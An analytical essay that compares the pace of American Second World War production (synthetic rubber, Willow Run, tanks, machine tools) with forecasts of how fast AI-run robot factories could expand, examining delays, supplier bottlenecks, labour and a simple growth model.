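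Synthetic rubber production was about 8,000 tons in 1941, 22,000 in 1942, 230,000 in 1943 and 750,000 in 1944. A government-financed plant made its first rubber in spring 1942, less than a year after the contracts were signed, but total output took another two years to exceed the country's 1940 rubber use. The table compares how long different programs took to reach full output. For rubber, the end point is the year synthetic rubber replaced most imports.

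| Program | Counted from | Months to full output |
|---|---|---|
| Detroit Tank Arsenal | start of construction | about 16 |
| New aircraft-engine plant | start of construction | 23 |
| Car-engine factory converted to aircraft engines | start of conversion | about 23 |
| Aircraft plant switched to a different type of plane | start of the change | 28 |
| Synthetic rubber | contracts of May 1941 | about 36 |

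Synthetic rubber took longest because it needed a chain of new chemical plants. The main type was made from two chemicals, butadiene and styrene, and a finished rubber plant was of little use until other plants could supply both. Butadiene was harder to get. Producers made it from petroleum or alcohol, and the petroleum plants needed compressors and heat exchangers that refineries also needed for aviation fuel. The alcohol plants were ready first and supplied most of the butadiene in 1943. Part of the delay came from the small 1941 goal. May (2019), in *Industrial Age Capacity at Information Age Speed*, quotes Knudsen's rule that the first year went to tooling up and the second to production. If the government had started its 1942 program in 1940, it could probably have had large amounts of rubber by the time imports stopped.

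## Would robots that build factories be held back by the same delays?

Robots could end worker shortages like those of the war, but only after factories had made enough robots, and robot makers would still have to wait for buildings, tools and specialized parts. Forecasters who have done the calculations expect a fully automated economy to double its output in one to two years. They expect today's economy to take several years to reach that pace, and delays like those of 1941 to 1944 would slow growth most during that transition.

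### What forecasters take from the war

Scott Alexander, who rewrote the forecasters' text of *AI 2027* in a livelier style, uses Willow Run as a precedent for how quickly a superintelligence could build up industry. Denain and Rivière, whose report the research group Epoch AI published in April 2026, instead use the war as a statistical reference, comparing annual multipliers before and after a demand shock. The last column below divides the multiplier after the shock by the one before it.

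| Case | Before | After | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | about 4.7 |
| Small video-guided drones, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

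They conclude that a shock raises the annual multiplier by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases. That range leaves out rubber, which had the highest factor, and drones, which had the lowest. The drone figure is oddly low for an industry that went from artisan workshops to more than 2 million units a year. It may include drones unrelated to the war.

The multipliers depend heavily on which years are averaged. The 4.47 for American tanks matches the rise from 331 in 1940 to 29,497 in 1943, when output grew 12-fold in one year, 6-fold in another and 1.2-fold in a third. If the average ran to 1944, when the Army needed fewer tanks and output fell, it would be 2.7, hardly more than the 2.57 before the shock. Stopping in 1943 is reasonable for a forecast in which buyers always want more, but the multiplier then reflects fast growth that lasted only about two years.

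Denain and Rivière forecast robot production by applying the same acceleration to current growth. Makers produced about 81,000 four-legged robots in 2025, and output has been doubling every ten months, or growing 2.3-fold a year. Multiplying that by 1.4 to 2.2 gives annual growth of 3.2- to 5.1-fold, or a doubling every five to seven months, though they give the range as five to eight. Output of robotic arms, drones and wheeled robots would double every 10 to 16 months.

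Production of humanoid robots is harder to forecast. Output was only about 16,000 in 2025, mostly for research and marketing, and has been doubling every six months. Denain and Rivière treat that pace as an anomaly and assume it slows before any shock. If the shock came at the end of 2027, wartime acceleration would bring output to 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

Counting factories and parts instead gives lower numbers: 1.5 to 3 million a year looks clearly achievable, 5 to 10 million plausible, and anything above 15 million would need things to go unusually well. One reason the numbers are lower is that companies would spend much of 2028 building capacity. American arms makers had to wait for factories too, but some of that wait began with French and British orders, before the American program started, which may be one reason the wartime rates look faster.

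### Estimates that don't rest on the war

Forethought bases its estimate of about a year for the first doublings on two rough calculations. One starts from the roughly 48 cents of value that American manufacturers produced in 2022 for every dollar of physical capital. If all that output had been new factories and machines, the capital stock would have doubled in about two years. Labor costs and construction time lengthen the estimate, but running factories day and night shortens it, and better management by AI might shorten it by another factor of two to four. The result is a year or less.

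The other calculation estimates how soon a humanoid robot would earn back its cost. A $100,000 robot that does the work of six people, each earning $40,000 a year, would do so in five months. But doubling the number of robots every five months would mean building factories in weeks, which would be very expensive if it were possible at all. Forethought therefore lengthens the estimate to one to two years, then halves it because AI would replace the designers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's price. Forethought trusts this method less than the first.

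Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, starts from the US government's input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other, such as the electricity, ore and machining that go into aluminum smelting. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry holds. From these he calculates how fast the economy could grow if machines did all the work and industry used all its output to build more capacity. With 2017 production methods, output would double about once a year.

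The details are in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, his series of technical posts from the same year. In the central case, the economy grows at 0.79 a year, compounded continuously, and doubles in ten and a half months. Costlier mining and energy, together with construction delays, lower the rate to 0.59 and lengthen the doubling time to 14 months. If people consumed part of the output, the doubling time might be about 26 months. According to the essay, even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and computing would make no significant difference, but in the series the same increase lengthens the doubling time from ten and a half months to 18.

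Binder's central case also borrows from the war by assuming that every plant runs around the clock except for maintenance, "as in wartime mobilization." Wartime aircraft plants didn't run that hard. By Ilzetzki's measure, the median plant reached 52 percent of round-the-clock operation at the end of 1942, and Willow Run ran two nine-hour shifts six days a week, or 108 of the week's 168 hours. Robots might well keep plants running around the clock, but the war is not evidence that a whole economy can.

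Today's economy would need years to reach this growth rate because it makes too little machinery and metal. In the fastest-growing economy, machinery would be about 17 percent of output, compared with 1 percent today. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* follows the transition industry by industry, assuming consumption stays at its present level. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months because those industries start small. Electricity is the slowest of the essential industries because it is already large and power plants need a lot of capital. Its output doubles in about four years and again about two years later.

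The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* is more optimistic about the long run. If robot-run industries dropped offices and other things that only people need, and chose cheaper methods, they might double their output every four to eight months with existing technology.

These estimates cover only what production methods would allow, not whether people would let it happen. The person who reposted Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood."

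### What a delay does to growth

Suppose working plants can produce new plants at a rate *r*, measured as a share of the working stock per year, and each new plant yields nothing for its first *L* years. The plants starting up today are then the ones that a smaller economy began *L* years ago. If the economy grows at a steady rate *g*, it was smaller at that time by a factor of e^(−gL), so

g = r × e^(−gL)

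doubling time = ln 2 ÷ g

If r = ln 2, or about 0.69, the stock doubles every year with no delay and every two years with a two-year delay. The second figure is consistent, because if the stock doubles in two years, today's new plants came from an economy half the present size. They therefore add half of 0.69, or 0.35 a year, and growth at that rate doubles the stock in two years.

The table gives other cases, including one in which the machines are four times as productive. These figures are illustrative calculations, and none of the forecasters published them.

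| Delay before a new plant yields anything | Doubling time, if 12 months without delay | Doubling time, if 3 months without delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 3 months |
| 6 months | 16 months | 6 months |
| 1 year | 19 months | 8 months |
| 2 years | 24 months | 12 months |
| 3 years | 29 months | 15 months |

A one-year delay therefore slows growth without stopping it. But delays matter more as machines improve. When new plants take two years to start, machines that are four times as productive cut the doubling time only in half. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses the same relation and also concludes that, at high growth rates, the length of the delay largely determines the pace of growth.

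*L* is usually shorter than the time it takes to build a factory, because builders spend the money gradually. If they spend it evenly, the average dollar is tied up for half the construction period. The ramp adds about half its own length to the delay if output climbs steadily to the rated level. An average wartime aircraft plant took 18 months to produce its first aircraft and another 13 to reach full operation. That makes *L* about 15½ months (9 plus 6½) and the doubling time about 1.7 years.

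Modern builders can be much quicker. Tesla's Shanghai car plant went from ground-breaking to trial production in eight months. If such a plant then took a year to reach full output, L would be ten months and the doubling time about 1.5 years. Producing the first unit in less than half the time saves only two or three months per doubling, because the ramp takes nearly as long as before and the machines are no more productive.

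Delays matter much more at the start. In Binder's model of the transition, which assumes that everything above today's consumption is reinvested, electricity output first doubles after 2.4 years if new capital works immediately. The first doubling takes 4.1 years with a half-year delay and 5.6 years with a one-year delay, so each month of delay adds about three months. Presumably this is because the delays happen one after another. Machine makers have to expand before they can equip the factories that make generators, and those factories have to expand before anyone can build more power plants. Wartime synthetic rubber depended on a similar chain and was among the slowest programs to reach full output.

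Denain and Rivière estimate that building a new factory in China usually takes 10 to 12 months, or six to nine when cost is no constraint. In most Western countries, they estimate, it takes two years or more. How long a robot boom took would therefore depend a lot on where it happened and how many of the wartime delays recurred.

### Drawings, tools and design changes

Ford lost about six months to drawings that were out of date before they reached Detroit. AI could probably remove most of that delay. Redrawing parts is cognitive work, which Forethought expects AI to automate before physical work, partly because cognitive work is entirely virtual and there is more data on how people do it. Ford had 200 engineers on the job, and an AI company could assign the equivalent of many thousands. When a designer moved a rivet hole, software could find every affected part and tool the same day.

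It would be harder to speed up discovering details that were missing from the drawings. Consolidated's mechanics adjusted parts to make them fit, and little of what they knew was on paper. A robot maker that handed its design to another company would have the same trouble wherever its own workers corrected errors by eye. Denain and Rivière consider setting up a production line more important than putting up the building around it. Setting up includes testing precision equipment and developing the process, which requires making real parts and measuring them.

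Each of Ford's steel dies took weeks or months to make. Robots could do this work without stopping, so a die that took twelve weeks on Willow Run's 108-hour week would take just under eight. More toolmakers could also make more dies at once, which would shorten the wait for a full set of tools but not for any single die.

Some steps, such as curing concrete and furnace linings, take a fixed time however many robots are available. In the third part of his series, Binder assumes that AI could cut the time needed to bring heavy plants such as smelters and refineries into service by about two-thirds. He bases his fastest times on the best projects so far, with all regulatory delay removed, so they are a guess about what every project could achieve.

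Fast growth would also change which tools are worth making. If money could double in a year, a durable machine that pays for itself over a decade would be a poor investment, and Binder expects cheaper, shorter-lived equipment to replace it. He also calculates that if labor were free, American production methods from 1947 would allow more than twice the growth rate of methods from 2017, because factories in 1947 used more workers and less machinery for the same output. If he is right, robot makers should copy the soft dies and adaptable tools of the older aircraft companies more than Ford's steel dies, so that they can start sooner and lose less when a design changes.

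Robot designs would probably change. Combat showed that the B-24 needed a nose turret, and the first robots in real factories will also have faults that nobody predicted. Robot technology is also moving quickly. Tesla's current Optimus humanoid has about 50 actuators, the parts that produce movement, in each hand. Denain and Rivière estimate that if much of the industry adopted hands that complicated, each robot could need three times as many precision gears, or more. A supplier that had just tooled up for simple hands would have to expand again.

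Design changes should be less disruptive for robots than they were for bombers. Makers can improve a finished robot by changing its software, which the Army could not do for a B-24 at a modification center. Denain and Rivière also note that software has often made up for limited hardware. They cite the company Physical Intelligence, whose robots do high-precision tasks with simple grippers.

A robot that builds factories also doesn't have to beat an enemy. The Army used most of Ford's outdated B-24Es for training, but a robot maker could keep an outdated model doing productive work as long as it still earned its cost. This advantage would shrink if countries were racing to build better military robots, because they would have the same reason as the Army to keep changing the design.

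### Workers and housing

Robots would help most with labor. Ford had to keep training newcomers at Willow Run because so many workers left. A new robot can run the same software as an experienced one, so it needs no training, and it won't quit, join the army or have to commute 49 miles. Learning curves would also work differently, because a method that one robot learned could be copied to all the others overnight.

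The robots would have to be built before they could help, and Forethought thinks it would take years to make the first few million even after someone had developed a perfect humanoid. In the meantime, people would build most of the factories and work in them. Binder expects investors to compete for construction workers, and thinks factories might employ more people during the boom than before it.

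Building and running humanoid factories could take a very large number of people. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would require 110 million square feet of floor space, about 40,000 workers to build the factories and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. American airframe plants happened to have the same floor space in December 1943, when the industry employed more than 900,000 people. Eighty years of automation and the difference in product explain some of the gap in employment.

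But the low staffing estimate comes from battery and car plants. RoboFab, the humanoid factory from which Denain and Rivière take their floor-space figure, plans 500 staff in 70,000 square feet. At that ratio, 110 million square feet would need nearly 800,000 people. They acknowledge that RoboFab's staffing implies more workers than the car-plant range, but expect larger factories to need fewer people per square foot. If they are wrong, the first humanoid factories would have to hire on a wartime scale.

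AI might get much more out of these workers. Forethought estimates that physical output could rise tenfold if AI coached workers through cameras and microphones they wore, management improved, and people moved from desk jobs to manual ones. The estimate is based on differences between average and top workers and firms, and nobody has tried such coaching across an economy. Output per worker at Willow Run rose about sevenfold in 13 months, so gains of that size are possible from a low starting point, but better instructions would not have provided missing fixtures.

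If robots could do 19 of every 20 tasks, Binder argues, production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers, because the people released from those tasks could all do the remaining one. That would work if the remaining task were simple and could be done anywhere. If it were inspecting welds at a site with no housing nearby, growth would stop much earlier. In 1943 Detroit had plenty of workers, but Willow Run couldn't keep enough of them.

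Housing would matter much less to a plant run by robots. Willow Run's peak workforce of about 42,500, on 54-hour weeks, worked about 2.3 million hours a week. About 14,000 robots could match that if they worked without stopping and at the same speed as people. *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts a robot's power use at about one kilowatt, so they would need about 14 megawatts, plus some for computing. A power connection of that size is much easier to supply than homes for tens of thousands of people.

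The builders would still need somewhere to live at first, and local politics could still cause delays. The people who fought Bomber City objected to its future residents, and neighbors of a robot factory would presumably object to the power lines or the loss of jobs. Binder expects that if one American state banned the robots, the factories would go to another, which would limit the delay from any single dispute. Disputes in many places at once would slow the country more.

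### Suppliers and machine tools

Almost 1,000 factories and suppliers made parts for Ford's bombers. A humanoid robot needs fewer kinds of parts, and most of them, such as cameras, bearings and batteries, are already made in such large numbers that a tenfold or even hundredfold rise in robot output would hardly strain suppliers. The exception is the reducer, a set of gears between a motor and a joint that turns speed into force. The design that Denain and Rivière study uses six planetary reducers, and the world makes about 3 million of these a year. Even if all of them went into humanoids, there would be enough for 500,000 robots a year, about 30 times current output.

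They think suppliers could raise reducer output 10- to 30-fold by 2030 in response to a demand shock. In the war, machine tool makers raised their shipments 6.6-fold in three years, with the government as a guaranteed buyer for much of that time. Reducer makers would have to grow faster than that, but they have some advantages. Many American toolmakers had been afraid to expand, whereas Chinese reducer makers already accept low margins to expand, and they are close to their customers. Reducers also don't need the extreme precision or clean rooms that chips do. But the companies that make gear-cutting machines would be getting orders from every other robot supplier at the same time.

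This was the wartime problem with machine tools, for which buyers waited six to twelve months. Part of such a wait is the time it takes to make the machine, and the rest is the queue. Binder leaves queues out of his estimates of long-run growth. For example, he counts an electrical transformer as taking three months to make, although buyers now wait years for one. That is reasonable for an economy that already has enough transformer makers, but during the transition buyers also have to wait in the queue. He does acknowledge that the machine tools needed to make more robots are in short supply.

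Robots could shorten the queues by running the toolmakers' existing machines through the night, as wartime firms did with extra shifts. Sending the first robots to toolmakers would also help, because if the first 10,000 capable robots all went to warehouses, they would do nothing for reducer output. Where investors sent them would depend on prices, and a gear maker with a two-year order book could presumably pay more than a warehouse.

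Chips might be a tighter limit than gears, because every robot needs computing and chip factories take a long time to build and start. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader suggested that chips could be the main bottleneck. Binder answered that chip production is a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, so the economy could make up for long lead times by building more chip factories. He added that he had not studied the question in detail and that a chip bottleneck might be hidden inside one of his larger categories. His answer is stronger for the long run than for the first few years, because extra chip factories don't add to supply until they are finished.

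### War production and robot production

Unlike a finished B-24, a finished robot could help build the next factory, so growth in an automated economy could compound in a way that wartime growth did not. If the first robots went into making more robots, gears and machine tools, output could keep accelerating past the point where munitions output leveled off. The wartime record can't show how fast that would be, because even the toolmakers, whose machines could have equipped more toolmakers, sold most of them to weapons plants.

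The war is better evidence that an economy can change what it makes. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, machinery's share of output would have to rise to about 16 times its present level. Munitions' share rose about 18-fold between 1939 and 1942. Such a shift therefore seems feasible in about three years when a government insists on it, although the United States also had millions of unemployed people in 1939.

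Basic production grew much more slowly than weapons production during the war. Industrial output as a whole rose 89 percent from 1939 to January 1943, a doubling time of nearly four years. Weapons makers could grow faster for a while by taking steel from car makers. An industrial explosion would have to expand steel and electricity as well, so industry as a whole is a more useful comparison than Willow Run's bomber an hour. Binder gives four years for the first doubling of electricity, which is close to the wartime pace for all industry.

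Converting existing plants would help only once, as it did in the war. Denain and Rivière estimate that fully retooling an American car plant can take six to ten months, compared with two years or more for a new plant. They cite Ford's Louisville plant, which switched from gasoline to electric cars in eight to ten months. But Louisville was still making cars afterwards. The wartime conversion of car-engine factories to aircraft engines took about 23 months. A robot line would need a different mix of machines from a car line, so converting a car plant to make robots would probably take somewhere between these two times.

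Binder finds that reusing existing capital would bring forward the doubling of electricity by a few months at most. He assumes that people keep consuming as much as they do now, so most buildings and machines stay in use, and much of the rest is housing, which is little use for making machines. The wartime government was willing to stop car production altogether, but Binder found almost no difference when he let people put off buying durable goods, which are less than 2 percent of consumption. Conversion could therefore give robot production a quick start without speeding up the industries that would limit it later.

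The wartime government was also the main buyer, paid for most of the new plants and could ban competing products. A peacetime boom would rely mostly on private investors. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing labor at $30 an hour around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks, a much stronger incentive than aircraft makers had in 1940. The first robots would earn the most, because each additional million would push down the price of the work they do, and investors in a factory that opens in two years would have to guess how far that price would fall.

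There would also need to be enough demand. One commenter on Binder's first post asked who would buy a car every other day. Others replied that rival powers in an arms race could absorb any amount of output, which would make governments buyers much as they were in the war. Binder makes a similar argument in his essay, noting that a two-year lead in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian governments might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion. One possible reason, judging by the war, is the power to stop civilian production, since being able to halt car production greatly helped the munitions program.

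Emergency powers might speed up the first doubling of electricity more by shortening delays than by raising money for more factories. In Binder's model, that doubling takes 4.3 years in an economy that reinvests half its output and faces half-year delays. It takes 5.3 years if the economy reinvests only 30 percent, and 5.8 years if it still reinvests half but the delays last a year. A government might shorten the delays by approving sites in days and sending scarce transformers to the power plants that need them most.
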